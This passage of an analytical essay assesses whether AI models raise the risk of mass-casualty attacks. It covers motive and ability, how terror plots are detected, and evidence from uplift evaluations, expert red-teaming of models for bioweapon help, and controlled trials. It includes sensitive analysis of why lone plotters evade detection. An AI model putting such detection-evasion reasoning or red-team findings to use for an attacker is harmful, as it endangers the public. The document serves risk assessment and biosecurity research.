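Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that this protection was disappearing. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared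 it would empower "extreme individuals".

More than a quarter of a century later, no individual has caused destruction on the scale Joy feared. One reason may be that having access to published knowledge does not make someone able to use it. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could give people that ability. He calls Joy too pessimistic but agrees that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and adds that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has an advanced degree, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and is therefore unlikely to give up that life to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to kill but lack the skill and discipline. AI could guide such a person through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix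 a computer.

The argument fits Becker's model well, in which people with better legal opportunities commit fewer crimes because they have more to lose. People who train in biology for years usually gain both the skill needed for an attack and a career they could lose, but AI could give that skill to people who have no such career.

The number of people with both the motive and the skill to cause mass death depends on how the two are correlated, as some invented figures illustrate. In a country of 100 million adults, suppose 1 in 100,000 has the motive and 1 in 10,000 has the skill. That makes 1,000 people with the motive and 10,000 with the skill. If the two were unrelated, there would be roughly a 1 in 10 chance that anyone had both. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely to have the motive, the chance would be about 1 in 100. But if AI gave the skill to just 1% of those with the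 motive, 10 people would have both.

Nobody has measured this correlation, and some evidence seems to contradict it, since many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of ability, those who succeed will have it even if most people with the motive don't. This is a fair point about successful attackers, but it would be weaker if those who tried and failed were just as well educated.

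### Aum Shinrikyo, Ivins and Kaczynski

Amodei gives three examples of capable people who did turn to killing.

Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people and injured hundreds more in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to produce biological weapons but failed, even though Seiichi Endo, the member who worked on them, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Aum had the motive, the organization and more scientific training than almost any loner, so its failure is good evidence that a lack of ability can stop a determined group. The case also counts against a very strong negative correlation between scientific ability and the desire to kill, because trained scientists joined and worked for a cult that wanted to kill.

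Bruce Ivins was a US biodefense researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before any trial, and Amodei says only that he "seems" to have been behind the attacks. If the FBI was right, Ivins killed people despite having expertise and a career to lose. It is much less clear that he wanted mass death, since investigators suspected that he hoped to revive support for an anthrax vaccine program. Amodei says that a lack of ability kept all of these attackers from using a contagious disease, but Ivins may not have wanted to use one.

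Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. He had intelligence, patience and a willingness to kill, but he lacked the expertise to kill on a larger scale. Joy thought society was lucky that he was not a molecular biologist. Of the three cases, he comes closest to the person Amodei worries about, since AI might have supplied that expertise. It is uncertain whether he would have used it for mass killing, because he mostly chose individual victims.

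Only Aum's attack clearly caused severe harm by California's threshold. The other two cases show that a capable person may be willing to murder but not try to kill as many people as possible. So an estimate that counts every murderer as a potential mass killer will be too high.

### Would more people attack if they could?

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that no one may want to use a model for an attack, even if it could help with one. He has rarely heard this objection. Biological attacks could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people and don't match the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. They could also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience even with an AI guiding them.

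He adds that styles of murder follow fashions. In the United States, serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He thinks this shift happened because murderers copied one another, and he sees no technological change behind it. The rarity of attacks like the one in London also supports the objection, because many more people could have carried one out than ever tried.

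Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none. Organized terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown great patience. People have already used AI models in attacks, though not biological ones. Advances in biology could eventually allow more selective attacks, which might attract people with different motives. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as the ability becomes widespread, but that the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

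The point about fashion probably supports his side more than the objection. If killers copy well-known methods, a single widely reported success could end the present lack of interest in biological weapons. Jenkins also describes spurts of terrorism in which one attack inspires another. The use of AI in other attacks is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that violent people use new tools for the kinds of violence they already prefer.

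Amodei also argues that even an extremely rare motive has to appear only once. That is true, but we also need to know how long that might take. A 1 in 10 annual chance of an attack justifies very different precautions from a 1 in 10,000 chance, even though an attack could eventually happen in either case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people would choose this kind of attack and persist with it if they were able to. We can't settle that by studying past attacks, because almost nobody has been able to carry out an attack of this kind.

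### Restraints that AI leaves in place

AI doesn't change the penalties for mass murder or the text of the treaties. It doesn't directly make killing less abhorrent, so most people who gain the ability to cause mass death will never want to use it. Political movements could still lose supporters by carrying out such an attack. Even with perfect instructions, anyone who needs regulated materials still has to get past the controls on them, including any checks on DNA orders.

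Some restraints weaken only for people who work alone. Aum had to find members willing to take part, and each of them could have refused or revealed the plan. A person who gets the same help from a model doesn't have to win over anyone with moral objections. The chance of capture could rise or fall.

The effect of AI therefore depends on what restrains a particular attacker. A separatist party that wants international recognition would probably avoid a biological attack even if it had excellent scientists. Aum had already given up most of the other restraints, so a better scientific adviser might have helped it a great deal.

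## Establish how plots are found before they succeed

Preventive policing means finding and stopping people before they carry out an attack. It works only if some sign of the plot reaches a person who can act on it. The risk from a given attacker therefore depends partly on the chance that nobody notices a sign or follows up on it.

### Where warnings come from

Many plotters reveal their plans to others before they attack, which researchers call leakage. They may boast to a friend, confide in a relative or post something online. Leakage helps only if someone who learns of the plan reports it. A RAND article republished by Giving Compass describes a woman who called for help after learning that her grandson was planning a mass attack. According to the article, people are much more likely to talk to the potential attacker or do nothing.

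Strangers can notice a plot too. In January 2006 a group of men took a videotape to an electronics store to have it copied onto a DVD. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) recounts that an employee saw men on the tape chanting and firing what he took to be automatic rifles. He wasn't sure it was serious, but he talked it over with his family and called the police the next day. The FBI then placed two informants in the group, and in May 2007 agents arrested six men over a plot to kill soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Tips like this depend on people trusting the police enough to call them, including people who live close to extremists.

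Informants and undercover agents are most useful against plotters who want help. Someone looking for weapons or recruits has to ask other people, and one of them may be working for the police.

Investigations of ordinary crimes uncover plots when the plotters break other laws and an officer recognizes what the evidence means. In 2005 a gas station robbery led police to a group planning attacks around Los Angeles. Suppliers can also help if they know what a normal order looks like and whom to tell about an unusual one. In 2011 an American chemical company reported a suspicious order by Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and the FBI arrested him within weeks.

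Intelligence collection includes intercepted messages, agents abroad and information from allied governments. It usually depends on the plotter being in contact with someone the agencies already watch. IBTimes UK reports that British investigators came across an email to Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway in 2009. They told the United States, which began to monitor the email account.

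### Studies of foiled plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used public sources to study 86 plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009. It covered plots of any ideology that were intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18 of the plots, and the other 68 were foiled. The first clue to the foiled plots came from the public in 20 cases, federal police in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in 13. The public or police were therefore first to notice about 81% of the foiled plots.

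Most of these clues were obvious. In 29 of the 68 cases, someone reported a specific plot or the plotters gave it away themselves. These include 12 tips from the public and 12 cases in which a plotter approached an informant or undercover agent. Investigations of other crimes uncovered another 12 plots. Only one case began with a report of someone apparently scouting a target, although police pay a lot of attention to such behavior. Reports of stockpiled weapons or materials were never the first clue, but they were among the most common evidence once an investigation had begun. The Aldawsari case, which came after the study period, shows that a supplier can also be the first to notice.

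*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, seems to give the government a much larger role. It covers 121 jihadist plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 82% were wholly or partly foiled. Of the foiled plots, 36% were foiled mainly through surveillance, 29% through an informant, and only 17% through tips from the community or family.

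The two studies differ mainly because Strom and colleagues recorded who noticed the first clue, while START recorded the primary way each plot was foiled. The Fort Dix case began with a tip and ended with informants, so Strom and colleagues could credit it to the public and START could credit it to informants. Strom and colleagues would also count an FBI informant who hears about a plot as federal police.

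The cases also differ. Fewer than half of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues* had links to al-Qaeda, its allies or people they inspired, whereas all of START's cases were jihadist. Security services have watched jihadists especially closely since 2001, so they were probably more likely to discover jihadist plots themselves.

Dahl's study is larger and covers only unsuccessful plots. It includes 176 against Americans, at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Authorities or other outsiders stopped 89 plots inside the United States. Informants, undercover agents or public tips helped stop 66 of them, and intercepted communications helped stop 11. The pattern was different abroad, where foreign or overseas intelligence contributed to 22 of 39 cases and human sources to 14.

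Dahl argues that most plots fail when somebody gives the authorities precise information about them. After September 11, many people concluded instead that the government already had the information it needed to prevent attacks but had failed to "connect the dots", which Dahl argues is usually wrong. Strom and colleagues similarly found that links to other investigations or intelligence files triggered the full investigation in only 3 of their 68 foiled cases. But both studies rely on public information, which probably leaves out much of what intelligence agencies do.

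### The dispute over bulk surveillance

In January 2014 the New America Foundation, a think tank, published a study of 225 people in the United States, or Americans abroad, whom it linked to al-Qaeda or similar groups. The foundation examined how each investigation began. Surveillance of any kind by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, started 7.5% of the cases, and the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records started at most 1.8%.

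Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, called the study fatally flawed. The NSA mostly targets foreigners overseas, so a list of American residents and citizens is a poor place to look for its successes. Its best operations may never lead to a criminal case, and prosecutors often can't or won't reveal its part in those that do. Some of the cases predate the laws that authorized the programs. Wittes also objected that information can be important long after an investigation begins, for example by showing whether a bomber had accomplices.

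The last objection is a good one for judging what the programs are worth. It matters less for estimating whether a plot will go unnoticed, because that estimate depends on how investigations start. The figures are decent evidence that bulk phone records rarely gave the first warning of a plot by someone living in the United States. They provide little evidence about plots that the NSA helped to stop abroad.

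### People who plan alone

A lone plotter has no accomplices who might talk, but often still reveals something. According to the Department of Justice, the FBI studied 52 lone-offender terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that in 25% of the cases at least one other person knew of the offender's research, planning or preparation. In every case, bystanders had at some point worried about the offender's behavior.

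Worrying behavior is common, and most people who worry their relatives never attack anyone. Knowing about actual preparations is a much more useful warning, but it was available in only a quarter of these cases.

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, found more leakage among 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Nearly half had revealed their plans, and about 44% of those had specifically mentioned a mass shooting. Leakage was more common among people who were suicidal or had received counseling, and Peterson and colleagues suggest it may often be a cry for help. If so, leakage may not be as common among people who are patient, ideologically committed and not in crisis.

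Both studies include only attacks that took place. They leave out everyone whose leakage got them caught, so leakage among all plotters is probably more common than either study suggests. A wider RAND study, which includes attacks that never happened, looked at 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people in a public place. More than half were stopped before anyone was hurt, and the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* credits public reporting with preventing almost two-thirds of the foiled plots.

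Even so, lone plotters succeed more often than groups. CNA (2025), a US research organization, attributes this to their leaving few traces. *Building on Clues* found that individuals carried out nearly 30% of their plots and groups 16%. START classified few plotters as true or possible lone wolves, who have no outside guidance or face-to-face contact with supporters, but 63% of those had some success. In a keynote published by the University of Oslo, the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser cites a 2016 Norwegian study of jihadists in Europe, in which individuals went undetected in 57% of cases and groups in 26%.

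These rates also reflect the kinds of attack individuals choose. Many use a knife, a gun or a vehicle, which takes little preparation and so gives others little time to notice the plot. A lone plotter attempting something more complicated might be easier to find.

### The latest figures from Europe

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and 3 failed. The total for 2024 was 58, of which 34 were completed.

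The overall share foiled, 44%, combines very different kinds of attack. Authorities foiled 15 of 24 jihadist attacks and 4 of 5 right-wing ones, but none of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks, which mostly targeted buildings or vehicles and caused no reported casualties. Without those 12, the share rises to 61%. The higher figure is probably a better guide to mass-killing plots, although few of the remaining attacks would have killed dozens of people.

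Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with bladed weapons. The share of attacks foiled varied widely by country. France foiled 8 of its 10 jihadist attacks, while all 4 recorded in Germany were completed. These numbers are small and each country uses its own legal definition of a terrorist attack, so they don't show that German police never stop jihadists.

### What the data leave out

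Plots that nobody noticed and that never led to an attack are missing from all of these studies. Dahl found only nine cases in which the plotters called off the attack themselves, and noted that we rarely hear about such cases. Including the unnoticed plots would lower the share of plots that authorities discover. Secret intelligence successes are also missing, and including them would raise that share.

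Leaving out foiled plots entirely would be worse. Nesser notes that completed attacks tend to be simple and involve one person, while security services are more likely to stop complicated plots by groups. The 2006 plot to blow up airliners leaving Britain might have killed more people than all jihadist attacks in Europe since the 1990s, but some major databases omit it because it never became an attack. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) found in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count attacks or plots. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not fix the problem.

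Stings can make the police look more successful than they are. In a sting, undercover officers pose as accomplices and may supply fake weapons, then arrest the suspect. START found 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the first expression of intent but allowed to reach the final stage, mostly with undercover officers involved. Some of these suspects might have killed people if they had met real terrorists, while others might never have found a weapon. According to *American Jihadi Terrorism*, a comparison of killings with unsuccessful plots, the FBI regards sting arrests as triumphs, but civil liberties groups suspect that people who plan attacks alongside informants are fundamentally different from terrorists.

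Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a database contains 100 plots, of which police foiled 80. If 30 of those 80 would have come to nothing without an undercover agent, police foiled 50 of 70 real plots, or 71%. If another 20 people made serious plans but gave up unnoticed, police discovered at most 70 of 90 real plots, even if they had some warning of all 20 completed attacks.

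The most serious limitation of this evidence for severe harm is that few cases involve weapons capable of mass death. Only 7 of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues* involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one of those was the 2001 anthrax attacks. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such plots go unnoticed. Such plots may take longer and require more unusual materials than a shooting, which would give others more to notice, but police and the public have much less experience recognizing them.

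### Estimate the chance that a plot goes unnoticed

It is best to start with cases that resemble the plot in question and to check whether the figures count all plots that nobody stopped or only those that nobody noticed. Attackers carried out 18 of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues*, or 21%. But in 7 of those 18 cases, there had been earlier clues, or the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Before September 11, for example, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had entered the United States but did not tell the FBI in time. So only 11 of the 86 plots, or 13%, seem to have gone unnoticed.

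For a lone attacker, the studies suggest a much higher starting estimate of the chance of success, perhaps between 30% and 60%. The range is wide because the studies cover different countries and define "lone" and "success" differently. An analyst could start near the top of the range for a simple attack and go lower for one that needs long preparation or regulated materials. There is no standard formula for this adjustment, so it helps to break the chance of being stopped into parts. If there is a 70% chance that someone notices a sign, a 60% chance that they report it and an 80% chance that the authorities respond properly and in time, the chance of stopping the plot is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%.

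The longer a plot lasts, the more chances someone has to notice it. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, estimated that plots lasted an average of 270 days, with 95% lasting between 33 and 750 days. He used 30 plots whose starting dates he could narrow down from court records and other public sources. Multiplying the number of new plots per year by their average length in years gives the number under way at any time. After correcting for missing dates, he estimated that number at between two and three.

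If a plot has a 10% chance of discovery each month, it has a 39% chance of lasting nine months undiscovered (0.9⁹). If preparation takes only three months, the chance is 73%. But most of the plots Kaplan studied ended in an arrest, and in cases like Fort Dix investigators let the plot continue while they collected evidence, so his average does not measure how long an attack takes to prepare.

### Why larger groups are easier to find

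Each extra member of a group is another person who might confide in someone, commit another crime or change sides. If each member independently has a chance r of exposing the plot, the chance that a group of n people stays unnoticed is

`P(unnoticed) = (1 − r)^n`

With a 10% risk per member, one person has a 90% chance of staying unnoticed, while ten people have only about a 35% chance.

| Members | 5% risk each | 10% risk each | 20% risk each |
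|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |

The members' risks are not really independent, because some groups are disciplined and others careless. Suppose half of all groups have a 2% risk per member and half have an 18% risk. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a group of ten goes unnoticed rises from 35% to about 48%, because the disciplined groups usually go unnoticed. But members also have to communicate with one another, and ten people form 45 pairs. If each pair adds a 1% risk of exposure to the original 10% per member, the chance falls from 35% to about 22%.

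The European figures that Nesser cites allow a rough check of the formula. If one person goes undetected 57% of the time, the formula gives a 32% chance that two independent people both go undetected, and 19% for three. Groups actually went undetected 26% of the time, so the average group was about as exposed as two or three independent individuals. If the groups typically had more than three members, the formula exaggerates the effect of adding members. Aum Shinrikyo, an extreme case, had many members and still attacked the Tokyo subway.

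A group may be more dangerous than an individual even though it is easier to find. Suppose ten people would have a 20% chance of carrying out a difficult attack if nobody intervened, and one person would have a 1% chance. If each person involved adds a separate 10% risk that the plot is exposed and stopped, the group's overall chance of success is about 7% and the individual's is 0.9%. But if AI could replace enough accomplices to give the individual half the group's chance of success if nobody intervened, the individual's overall chance would rise to 9%, higher than the group's.

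## Measure what AI adds to an attacker's ability

Researchers measure uplift indirectly, because they can't give a model to some plotters, withhold it from others and count the successful attacks. They test what models know, ask experts to seek dangerous help from them, run trials that compare people with and without AI, and study recorded misuse. Most of this work concerns biological weapons, because a lack of expertise has long kept people from making them.

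The right baseline for measuring what a model adds is whatever the attacker would otherwise use, which may be an internet search, last year's model or a hired specialist. For a group that can afford the specialist, a model adds little unless it is better, cheaper or more discreet.

### Knowledge tests

The quickest method is to give a model a difficult exam and compare its score with experts' scores. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR (2026), a group that tests AI models. Newer models do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the company tested the model, reports a score of 58%, compared with an average of 22% for experts. OpenAI and Google also report that their models beat the experts.

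The experts' score looks low partly because the exam is harsh. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version that counted an answer only if it identified every true statement in a list, and gave experts 15 to 30 minutes per question. But models also do well on longer tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all three.

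A model that knows less than experts probably can't replace them, so a low test score is reassuring. METR notes that companies relied on this reasoning until models overtook experts on most of the tests. A high score is harder to interpret. It shows that the model can answer well-phrased questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to use the answers. The grading may also be unreliable. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests because it doubts that designs that pass would work in reality.

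### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and judge how useful that help is. Unlike a fixed exam, red-teaming lets them follow up on an answer and look for weaknesses.

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). No specialist gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

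When three chemists disagree this much, we can learn little from their average. Red-teaming also usually lacks a group that attempts the same task without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists but can't reliably show how much a model helps people in general. The ratings are more informative when the same experts test two models. Biologists who had also tested the previous Mythos model rated the new one the same or lower, although it did better on most of Anthropic's general tests.

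The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. They found the model very strong at high-level planning and reviewing research. But it overstated what its designs could do, some of its figures were guesses, and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, which suggests a novice would get less reliable help.

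### Trials of planning on paper

A controlled trial measures what people gain from using a model, which an exam does not. In the best trials, researchers randomly choose who can use the model.

Two early trials, both published in 2024, found little benefit to attackers from using AI. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, either with AI models available in the summer of 2023 or without them. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mostly of historical interest because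 current models are far more capable.

Anthropic's trials in 2025 found larger effects. In an early trial, novices with Claude did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. In a later trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticize such trials for having only 8 to 10 participants. A higher score also doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of success, since a plan that earns 60% of the marks will still fail if an essential step is wrong.

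Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

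In this trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so many participants were probably making poor use of them. AI also did not help on the one task where organizers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because participants did not have to search for the paper. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping participants find the right source quickly.

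Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of an unreleased model, with 527 participants. Most had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some used only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

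The study counted uplift as material only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale. By this standard, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. It gave none for biological weapons, although the experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. After Amazon added safeguards, repeat tests found no material uplift.

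The 10% requirement can easily miss changes in small probabilities. The experts' lowest average estimate was that AI-assisted biological plans had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the model had raised that estimate tenfold, from 0.26%, the increase of 2.34 percentage points would have been too small to count. The threshold may be suitable for judging changes in a plan's quality, but it is poorly suited to judging changes in the chance of a catastrophe.

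Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead tests whether the company's new model, Beam, gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. This measures Beam's marginal risk, but not how much either model adds beyond an internet search. Reflection warns that the trial was small, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and that its result was not statistically significant.

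### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the most informative trial so far, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

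The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The organizers had planned for a large effect, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted one.

| Share completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing this result.

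AI appeared more helpful on the other measures. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in a core task involving routine laboratory skills, which 68.8% of people completed with AI and 55.3% without it. This difference was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

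Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the range includes both no benefit and a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates made the planned one uninformative, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been.

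The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The organizers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into a complete project.

### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

AI more than tripled accuracy in the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, but it had no clear effect on whether participants in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. Part of the explanation is that someone can read a correct description of a delicate procedure and still lack the practical skill to do it well. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

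Novices also have trouble recognizing bad advice. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, and people with AI were no more likely than people without it to choose the right materials. Exams don't reveal this problem because experts write the questions in precise terms and nobody has to act on the answers. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

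Participants may not have used the models well. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. But in the one task where the researchers could check, participants who used the models more did no better, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The need for practical skill is an obstacle for attackers, but it's easy to overestimate. Hong and colleagues expected one of the core tasks to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices did it using only the internet. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, a laboratory robot successfully carried out instructions written by an OpenAI model. A lone attacker would still need access to such a robot, and someone would have to notice when it went wrong.

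### Novices and experts

A model can make a novice competent, or it can help an expert do something few people can do. It may have one of these abilities without the other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Experts may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields.

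Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a threshold for each ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion.

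These decisions are partly precautionary. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 meets the CB-1 threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Such a result is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how much a model adds to an attacker's ability.

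When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it was much less certain about the CB-2 decision than with earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So a model can be below the threshold for replacing a top specialist and still be dangerous when a capable team uses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists a change to the threshold for new weapons, so decisions from different dates may not be directly comparable.

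Fewer trials have tested experts, but they also suggest that AI improves written plans. In a 2025 trial, biologists with PhDs scored almost twice as high on a planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with only the internet. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, experts with AI averaged 64%, compared with 37% for those without it, though even the best plans had flaws.

Anthropic also looked at whether AI lets general biologists match specialists. Five teams, each with a biologist and people skilled in using AI, spent 16 hours designing a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the general biologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model contributed.

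Experts would be harder to study in a laboratory because, as METR notes, they are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define. This gap in the evidence matters because experts start much closer to being able to carry out an attack. Suppose 1,000 untrained people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 10 trained people each have a 1 in 50 chance. Doubling the untrained group's chances adds 0.1 expected attacks, while doubling the trained group's adds 0.2, even though that group is a hundredth the size.

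### Does AI double or triple the chance of success?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. This is similar to the gains in Anthropic's trials, but those trials mostly scored plans and answers. His claim is about parts of the work, and the effect on a whole attack could be larger or smaller.

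Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so that the whole attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If AI doubles the chance at every step, the overall chance rises eightfold, to 8 in 1,000. If AI doubles the chance at only one step, the overall chance doubles, to 2 in 1,000. And if the attacker can't obtain a necessary material, the chance stays at zero however good the AI's advice is.

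Skeptics can point to the laboratory trial, in which AI did not help more people finish the core tasks, and to Amazon's much larger study, which found no material biological uplift. They can also argue that much of the information models provide is already online. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds limited evidence from controlled studies that general-purpose models substantially increased biological threats beyond what the internet already made possible.

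The skeptics are right that nobody has shown a doubling for a complete attack. But the laboratory trial does not refute Amodei, because its range for a typical task includes a doubling. The trial does make a tripling unlikely for the novices and models tested, but those models are now more than a year old. For current models without safeguards, a doubling at some steps seems plausible for a novice, and the evidence for people with training is at least as strong. Any estimate of the effect on a complete attack still rests mostly on judgment.

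### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Recorded misuse is the only evidence from actual attackers. On January 1, 2025, a US Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer." OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information, along with warnings.

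In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man of supplying him with materials, so he still needed help even with AI.

These cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but not that the chatbots made a difference. The soldier had military training, and both men could have searched the internet instead. The sheriff was talking about a new tool appearing in such crimes, not about whether the attack would have failed without it. Better evidence would be a failed attempt before the attacker turned to AI, or a serious mistake in the plan that the model corrected.

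Neither attack involved a biological weapon or came close to mass killing. The absence of biological cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people attempt biological attacks and investigators may never see conversations with an open-weight model. Records of AI use in cyberattacks are more extensive, partly because the model may carry out some of the work itself.

### Errors in reading the results

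A refusal from a model tested with its safeguards on does not show that the model is incapable, though it is commonly read that way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a refusal by Fable is not evidence about the underlying model's knowledge. Participants in RAND's 2024 study had trouble with refusals, which may have hidden some uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using models without the usual safety filters. Testing with safeguards on is still right for measuring what an ordinary customer can get from the product.

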